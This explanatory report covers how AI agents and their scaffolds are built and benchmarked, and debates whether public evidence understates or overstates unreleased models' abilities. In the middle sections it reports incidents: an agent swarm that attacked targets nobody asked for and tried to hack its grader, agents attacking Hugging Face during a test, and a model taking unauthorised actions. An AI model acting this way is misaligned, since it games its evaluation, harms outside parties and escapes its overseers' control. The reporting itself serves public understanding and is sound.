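# AI agents: why their development is hard to observe from outside, and what the public evidence shows

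## What an AI agent is and what traces its development leaves in public

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and seeing the results, until a task ends. The model is usually a large language model, a program that a company has trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent can open a company's files, change them, run a program and respond to a crash by trying something else, with little human help. Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and Codex, from its rival OpenAI, are two well-known agents that mostly do programming work. Perplexity's Comet clicks and types on web pages for a user.

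A few companies build the models that nearly all agents run on, and they do much of that work in private. The public learns about it from announcements, demonstrations, test scores and occasional outside assessments. Close observers disagree about how far to trust this evidence, and even about whether it overstates or understates progress.

Definitions of "agent" vary in strictness. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a very short one from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent products, uses a stricter definition. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as talk about them, work towards a goal without step-by-step instructions, and adapt to new tasks. The survey also screened for importance and public availability,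 and included 30 of 95 candidates.

### One run, step by step

Bug fixing is the standard example because one of the most widely used tests of agents is made up of bug-fixing tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how that research group runs the test, in enough detail to follow a single attempt. The example bug used here, an illustration from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, is a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

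The model first receives a message with the problem report, the location of the project's code, a budget and a list of two tools, a command line and a file editor. The budget is a number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model cannot read or edit the code directly, so it writes a request, called a tool call, to search for the login function. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and requests to open a file. It finds that the code never checks for an empty password, requests an edit, runs the project's tests, sees one fail and corrects the edit. After each turn, Epoch AI's software reports the remaining budget to the model. The task ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. This is the usual convention, which *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes for both coding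 agents and robots.

The evaluators then grade the fix by running unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. Here, one test would submit an empty password and confirm that the system refuses it. The fix passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else has broken. Before the run starts, Epoch AI cuts the network connection and deletes the project's later history, because it contains the human programmers' fix.

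A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, including all its steps. The full record of a run is its transcript. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the transcript from the outcome because the two can differ. For example, a travel-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Why the same model can be a weak or a strong agent

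In the run above, the model only read and wrote text. The scaffold, also called a harness, did the rest. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, a scaffold may determine which tools the model can call, what to keep when the conversation grows too long, whether to call other models for help, and whether to make several attempts and pick the best. Some of what a scaffold does is very simple. In the set-up of *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the controlling software resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description of the environment when needed.

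Small things like these matter because errors in a loop compound. A model that cannot run the tests has no way to detect that its fix failed. If the scaffold discards old output too early, the model may keep repeating the same search until the budget runs out.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Its maintainers ran all models in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, tried Claude Code instead. The maintainers reported the comparison, which covers four Anthropic models, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the scores.

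| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 looks better than Opus 4.5 when both run with CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 is far ahead with Claude Code, where its score reached 95% after the maintainers corrected errors in their grading. The maintainers were unsure why the ranking changed. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

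The effect is not always so large. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what agents can do, ran the same Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no meaningful difference between the two, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of repeated resamplings of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's general-purpose scaffold. In many runs it ended by offering further help when there was no user, a habit that makes more sense in a product built for conversation. These findings are compatible with the CORE-Bench jump if CORE-Agent was holding Opus 4.5 back and ReAct was not, which would mean that a better scaffold helps a lot only where the old one was limiting the model.

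Other comparisons fall in between. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified that range from 64.9% in a minimal scaffold to 72.7% in the vendor's own, though the test settings may also differ in other ways. Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that, at a given cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. Their data cover few scaffolds, most of them built for one particular test, so the finding may not apply to agents in general.

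Anyone who tests agents therefore has to choose between running every model in the same setup and elicitation, which means choosing the scaffold, prompts and budget so that a test shows what a model can really do. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in one minimal scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may leave some models short of their best. METR uses elicitation. Before the main test, its staff pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability on a small set of practice tasks. Poor elicitation produces a low score, and outsiders can't tell from the score whether the model or the scaffold is to blame. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, though the models had not changed.

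### What a score refers to

A success rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts. It is easiest to measure for a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can check automatically and quickly, such as fixing the login bug. A market study is not verifiable in this sense, because experts may disagree about whether it covers enough ground. Automatic checks can also be wrong. Epoch AI has estimated the error rate in SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, even though three annotators reviewed each task.

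To judge how hard a task is, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured time or success of skilled people on the same task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Because these people are new to each task, they are slower than someone who works on the same code every day, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. METR uses the baselines to calculate its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

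### From research result to release

An agent reaches the public in stages, and what outsiders can see changes along the way. The order of the stages can vary, and some systems never complete them all.

A developer may publish a research result while keeping the system behind it private. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the release included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that the checker accepted the central theorem. Outsiders can rerun that check rather than take OpenAI's word for it. But a proof does not show how many attempts failed, what scaffold the model worked in or how much the proof cost to find.

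Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that is still changing. Outsiders normally see none of them. The company may later publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests the company ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions some behaviour of earlier checkpoints and a version without safeguards that Anthropic used for certain tests, but most of its results come from the final version.

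Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. Mythos Preview entered this stage on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic published that date six weeks later, on 7 April. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) collect the limited information that companies have made public about this stage. Anthropic reported that its staff perceived an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reported that its researchers used Codex to debug the training of later Codex versions. Charnock and colleagues also want to know how long agents work without a human steering them, what share of a company's computing goes to internal models, and how many changes to the training process a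 human expert reviews. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies which details about internal deployment a company must disclose.

Some models may never be released, because a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Outsiders depend largely on what staff choose to tell them about such models. For example, Mills's report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources.

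With restricted access, a few selected outsiders can use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It also published a system card of more than 200 pages, the first time it had done so without releasing the model generally. The public could read the scores but not rerun the tests. METR followed on 8 May with an estimate for an early version of the model. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it publishes a figure only once a model is public and lacks the staff to measure every one.

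After general release, anyone can test a product independently, but it may differ from the strongest version. Later in 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a member of the public tests Fable 5 on a security task, the results reflect the safeguards as much as the model.

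Public documentation of released agents is also sparse. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Nine products came with scores on ability tests. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and 23 were fully closed, so outsiders could not inspect the scaffold. The survey deliberately excluded internal products and limited pre-releases, so these gaps are in the documentation of agents at their most visible stage.

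### Three questions behind one claim

When a company announces that its agent "can" do something, it may mean very different things. One is that the agent is able to do the task at all. A single genuine success is enough to show this, and a checked proof is about the best evidence of that kind.

Measuring how often an agent succeeds takes repeated runs. METR does six per task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, its GPT-5 agent succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do. The two can differ greatly for the same agent.

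Another question is whether the agent does the task in ordinary work, where instructions are vague, other people are involved and no unit test checks the result. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The project's programmers might send back the login fix even if it passed every test.

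People disagree about how accurately the public evidence shows what AI agents can do. Some think it understates agents' abilities, because companies use their most capable systems internally before outsiders can test them, if outsiders ever can. Sceptics think it overstates those abilities, because companies choose what to show and tests are easier than real work. Others think outsiders cannot tell who is right from what companies publish, and that only independent access to unreleased models, internal data and staff can settle the question.

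## The case that the most capable agents are out of public sight

People who think the public evidence understates agents' abilities argue that AI companies hold stronger models than they release, use those models in their own work, and have commercial and safety reasons to say little about this. If they are right, anyone who judges agents by the products on sale is judging older and weaker systems, and this error grows as the field moves faster.

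### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

In an early example from July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that it earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Nobody outside the company could use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 would come out soon but the company did not plan to release a model at the olympiad level "for many months". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI was selling at the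 time, ran on an earlier version with an older base model.

Much of OpenAI's staff learned of the new ability at roughly the same time as the public, though the public did not have access to the model. Scientific American reports that a three-person team had taken on the problem only a few months before the contest. An OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes wrote that people at such companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised even many colleagues.

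By autumn 2026 such results were arriving every few weeks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI system produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A much larger batch of results followed on 6 October, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an "internal frontier model".

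On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every method for solving a basic kind of logic problem needs time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Another was a construction showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof of this.

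Mills reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to get it. OpenAI's six papers on the smooth Poincaré conjecture followed on 4 December. Counterexamples to the conjecture are called exotic four-dimensional spheres. They are spaces that can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not if every step has to be smooth. The papers run to about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026).

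*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results of 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, an OpenAI subscription, and a paying customer can buy that much. If customers could not get the same results from the public models, the difference lay mostly in the model or its scaffold rather than in the computing budget. This is probably the best argument for the first premise, but it is incomplete. Measuring the gap would require running OpenAI's internal and public models on the same problems with the same budget, which only OpenAI can do.

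Sources in Mills's report of 24 November 2026 make a broader claim, that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, with rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. The sources say these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. In their replies, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

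The report gives no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a huge lead in mathematics and a modest one in ordinary office work. The sources also have a stake in the debate about release. Some told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, so they do not seem to be promoting their employers.

Some evidence has reached the public without any company choosing to show it, which makes it a useful complement to the announcements. In 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader that scored them. The incident does not show how a public model would have behaved in the same test.

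### How long the gap lasts

For a few models, enough dates are public to work out a delay or at least a minimum.

| Model | Public announcement | General release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | OpenAI planned to release nothing at that level "for many months" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | None; Claude Fable 5, a later Mythos model with safeguards, followed on 9 June 2026 |
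| OpenAI's model behind the results of 6 October | 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's "research" Claude | November 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 |

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 15 weeks before the general public got a model of this class, Fable 5 (release date from The Next Web). OpenAI wrote on 6 October that it was "working to responsibly release" the model behind its results, but it had not released the model seven weeks later.

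These delays fit the "months" the OpenAI researcher mentioned. A delay of that length matters more when progress is quick, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If he is right, a model three months behind the best one is further behind in ability than it would have been a year earlier. If a company decided to keep its best models for its own use, the delay would be indefinite.

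### Use inside the companies

Amodei says progress is faster because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He says this has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic. This would make internal deployment the most important use of the strongest agents, and one of the hardest to observe, because the agents' work produces another model.

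In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on the capabilities of future models (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rule would be pointless unless Anthropic would otherwise start using new models for this work sooner. The wait is also much shorter than the 15 weeks between the internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, so even with the rule, a model could be helping to build its successor long before customers can try it.

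How much these agents contribute is less certain. Amodei runs one of the companies and was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, and the case for that policy depends on the acceleration being real. Outsiders have few ways to check this account, though METR's assessment inside Anthropic is one. The public relies on the companies' own word more for internal use than for the other two premises.

### Reasons to hold back

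Companies have announced their safety reasons for withholding models, so these reasons are well documented. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic decided Mythos 5 was too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its unreleased model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI has since released Astra.

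Governments can also keep a model from the public. In the week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give new models to the US government 30 days before general release. A company that complies has a finished model at least a month before its customers do. On 12 June, three days after the release, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the government was worried about a published technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign-born employees, and the company had to disable both models for all customers.

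Companies have also paused work, and the effect on the gap depends on what they pause. In late July 2026 Anthropic reported two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Delays like these should narrow the gap because they slow the models that outsiders cannot see, whereas pausing a release widens it.

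Anthropic has also announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is one of the voluntary steps announced on 30 November with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out the company's case for slowing down. Any progress the company makes in the meantime will reach the public late. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had already reported in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models to select partners first, slowing some releases and pausing others, but that neither company was stopping.

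Evidence for the commercial reasons is more indirect, since companies rarely announce that they are withholding information for profit. Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and called a six-week delay very substantial for that reason. When leads are this short, details of how a company trains its models, or how much its own agents speed up its research, could be very useful to a rival.

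Companies can still publicise a model that they withhold. Anthropic published more than 200 pages on a model that it would not release generally, and OpenAI publicised its proofs for months. The third premise is too strong if it means that companies hide the existence of their best systems. It holds up better if it means that the public hears much less about methods, failures and daily use than about results.

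### What is missing about agents already on sale

Even for agents that anyone can buy, the public record has the gaps that Staufer and colleagues counted. They used language models to search for candidates and kept only products that were available by the end of 2025, worked without programming skills and handled general tasks. Each product also had to pass at least one test of importance:

- at least 10,000 web searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project
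- a developer worth at least $1 billion
- a developer that belongs to one of several named groups, such as the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The result was 12 chat products, 13 platforms for automating business tasks and five agents that operate a browser or a device.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, using public documents, websites and demonstrations without testing the agents themselves. The same researcher filled in a given field for all 30 products. A colleague reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

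The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That number is slightly uncertain, because a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product as having one. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products, and they found documented third-party testing for only three. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one field each.

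Perplexity's Comet shows how little a buyer may learn about an agent. It had the highest level of autonomy in the index, and users could not easily step in once it had started a task. The researchers found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark scores for it. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, had an outside firm try to break into its product but did not publish the method or results.

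Agents' activity on the web is hard to observe too. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site's owner may be unable to tell an agent's visit from a person's. For 21 products, the researchers found no documentation that the product tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

The index supports the claim that outsiders see little, but not the claim that the agents are better than they look. "None found" in the index means that the researchers found nothing public, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them. Those tests could have gone badly, and a company with a weak product has at least as much reason to leave out the scores as a company with a strong one.

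The index supports the case in one respect, because nearly all the products it covers run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google holds back a model, it limits both its own agents and those that dozens of other companies can offer.

### Hidden strength as advertising

The obvious objection is that companies benefit from seeming to have extraordinary models they haven't released. Customers, investors and recruits all prefer a company they believe is ahead. Even a warning that a model is too dangerous to release can work as a boast, because it implies that the model is powerful. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and "it is called 'existential risk.'"

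The timing somewhat supports the objection. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned in a report that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that days before the report, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Amodei's essay of 30 November appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

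But a motive to exaggerate does not make a statement false, and some of the evidence is hard to explain as advertising. Delaying a model by six weeks puts a company at some disadvantage in a close race, although outsiders know of the delay only because Anthropic announced it. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI. The objection is strongest against unsupported statements about how capable an internal model is, including Amodei's, and is a reason to discount them until there is evidence readers can check.

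### What a checked proof settles

Anyone can rerun the checker on a Lean proof to see whether it is valid. The mathematical results from unreleased models in autumn 2026 therefore support the case much better than anonymous sources or executives' essays do.

A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to decide whether it is the theorem that the company announced. OpenAI asked a committee of five physicists and mathematicians to examine its Yang–Mills result. On 3 November the committee was still checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish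 that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

杨 reports that the Lean proof on exotic spheres takes a different route from the accompanying papers. It proves that a counterexample to the conjecture exists. The papers contain further results that the formal proof does not cover, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which GeekRadar lists among the broader claims. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof may contain problems.

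A proof still doesn't show the failures, the cost or the human help behind it, but OpenAI supplied some of this information separately for the release of 6 October. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for open research problems, but a reader who saw only the successes would get a very different impression. The three-hour figure is an average per result, and may not include the computing spent on problems that yielded no publishable result.

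OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can check a proof, but they have to trust the company about the number of attempts, the computing used and the single prompt. Human work can also play a large part in a result even when the prompt is short. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the Yang–Mills construction builds on. Readers who do not know that work could easily overestimate how much of the result was new.

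The proofs show that companies had models with exceptional mathematical ability before the public could use them. But proofs are strictly verifiable tasks, and a model can be far ahead on them without being equally far ahead at running a project or dealing with customers. For other kinds of work, the evidence of a similar gap comes mainly from staff, executives and occasional incidents.

Some mathematicians would rather companies did not produce this evidence. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that nobody in the field asked for the work. It points out that an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI says it consulted, began its first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it needs such tests to develop useful tools for scientists.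 The association is concerned with research norms, but if companies followed the advice, outsiders would also lose their most reliable evidence of what unreleased models can do.

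## The case that public claims about agents run ahead of the facts

Most well-known sceptics accept that the best AI models can do remarkable things. They object when companies and commentators infer a general ability from one success, then use that to predict that agents will soon replace workers.

Scepticism about agents can mean a strong claim or a moderate one. The strong claim is that agents cannot do long autonomous work. A few checked cases of an agent finishing hours or days of work on a new task without human help would refute it. The moderate claim is that agents do such work unreliably, in narrow conditions, and with human help that the public rarely hears about. A single success would not refute this claim, but repeated runs on messy work with real consequences would, if agents almost always succeeded and the evaluators counted every human intervention.

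### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the moderate claim furthest. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026, in a talk published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

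The talk includes an example of what a success rate leaves out. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks and never on the others, so a company can give it the first group and have people do the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent tests his team examined distinguishes between the two.

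Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. According to Narayanan, accuracy "shot up dramatically" over about 24 months, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

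Newer models were noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their real success rate, and they broke fewer rules, such as the ban on unauthorised changes to a booking. But they improved much less at succeeding consistently on the same task. Overall reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The evidence is fairly narrow, since it comes from two tests with one scaffold each, and the customer service test had only 26 tasks after the researchers excluded 24 faulty ones.

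In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong. If agents become accurate enough, companies may accept a 1% error rate even when the errors are random. They reply that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They also concede that reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

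Narayanan concludes from this that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations, and running without human supervision. A coding agent whose work a programmer reviews lacks the third. When a reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, questioned the claim, Narayanan answered that it was ultimately empirical, and that he had seen no convincing counterexample in the year since he first posted it. A general-purpose agent with a good record of doing consequential work unsupervised at a hospital or bank would count against the claim.

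### What Marcus and Karpathy thought was missing

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, comes closer to the strong claim. In March 2025 he wrote that nobody could build reliable agents without solving hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up (Marcus, 2025). He thought agents also need common sense and sound reasoning, which generative AI alone would not supply. By August, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025), he doubted that language models would ever be a suitable basis for agents. In his view, they mimic the words people use while completing a task, without understanding what an action such as deleting a database means.

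His other argument is that a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it gets through 100 steps only about 37% of the time. If it makes one in 0.1% of its steps, it gets through about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small improvement per step could make agents succeed at long tasks quite suddenly. The calculation leaves out an agent's ability to notice a failed test and correct its work.

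Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, was more optimistic about the technology but thought it would take a long time. In October 2025 he said that people should speak of a "decade of agents" rather than a year. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) quotes one of his reasons: "They don't have enough intelligence". The forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* discusses a passage in which he describes a "march of nines", drawing on his time at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and every further nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set the same expectation against the straight line.

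Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about programming within three months. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he saw agents, particularly Claude and Codex, cross "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026, he said agents had barely worked before December and had been reliable since. He gave the example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain English description, solving problems on its own, and said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. His account deserves serious attention because he had publicly argued the opposite, but it is one expert's experience with his own projects, and he did not count failures.

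Marcus has changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. He took a moderate position in a post on X that traeai archived in July 2026, endorsing a New York Times test which found that AI "can excel regularly at complex tasks" but can be unreliable in charge of an entire job. In October, after reports of rogue agents at Anthropic, he compared agents to cars with defective brakes and wrote that they "simply cannot be trusted" (Marcus, 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). An agent can be untrustworthy and still very capable, and a recall on these grounds makes sense only if agents can do a lot on their own.

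In November, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, still held that language models lack reliability. He granted that one could argue things are improving, but said improvement may be too slow to justify the trillions that investors are spending. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Whether agents will repay the investment is a separate question from whether they work, since a company could go bankrupt selling agents that do useful work.

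### Clean tests and untidy work

Karpathy and Marcus judged agents largely by the products they saw. Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, instead criticizes the best-known measurement. METR's graph shows the time horizon of leading agents doubling every few months, and people often cite it as evidence that AI will soon replace skilled workers.

Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work to support this, and most of his evidence comes from METR itself. METR lists five differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of its tasks automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier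 half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

He also objects to the human baselines, partly on statistical grounds. On problems from METR's own code, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired for comparison. A task shown on the graph as five hours of work might take an expert one hour.

Many readers replied that the trend matters more than the exact number of hours. If the measured human time for every task is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answered that the errors are probably uneven, because experts may save more time on long tasks than on short ones, and because the solutions to some tasks but not others may have been in the models' training data. Another reader asked him to turn his criticism into testable predictions.

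The criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic is sound, and METR largely shares it. But the 30% figure comes from METR's original study of March 2025 and covers no later model, so it cannot show which tasks are hard for agents now. Even if Witkin is right about every flaw in the graph, agents could still be improving as fast as METR thinks, though the public would have weaker evidence for it.

### Human help and slow adoption

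Sceptics also suspect that people do more of the work than announcements suggest. In May 2026 Google said a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for about $900 in fees. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called the single-prompt claim misleading. A buyer who expects to type one sentence needs to know how much expert preparation went into the result.

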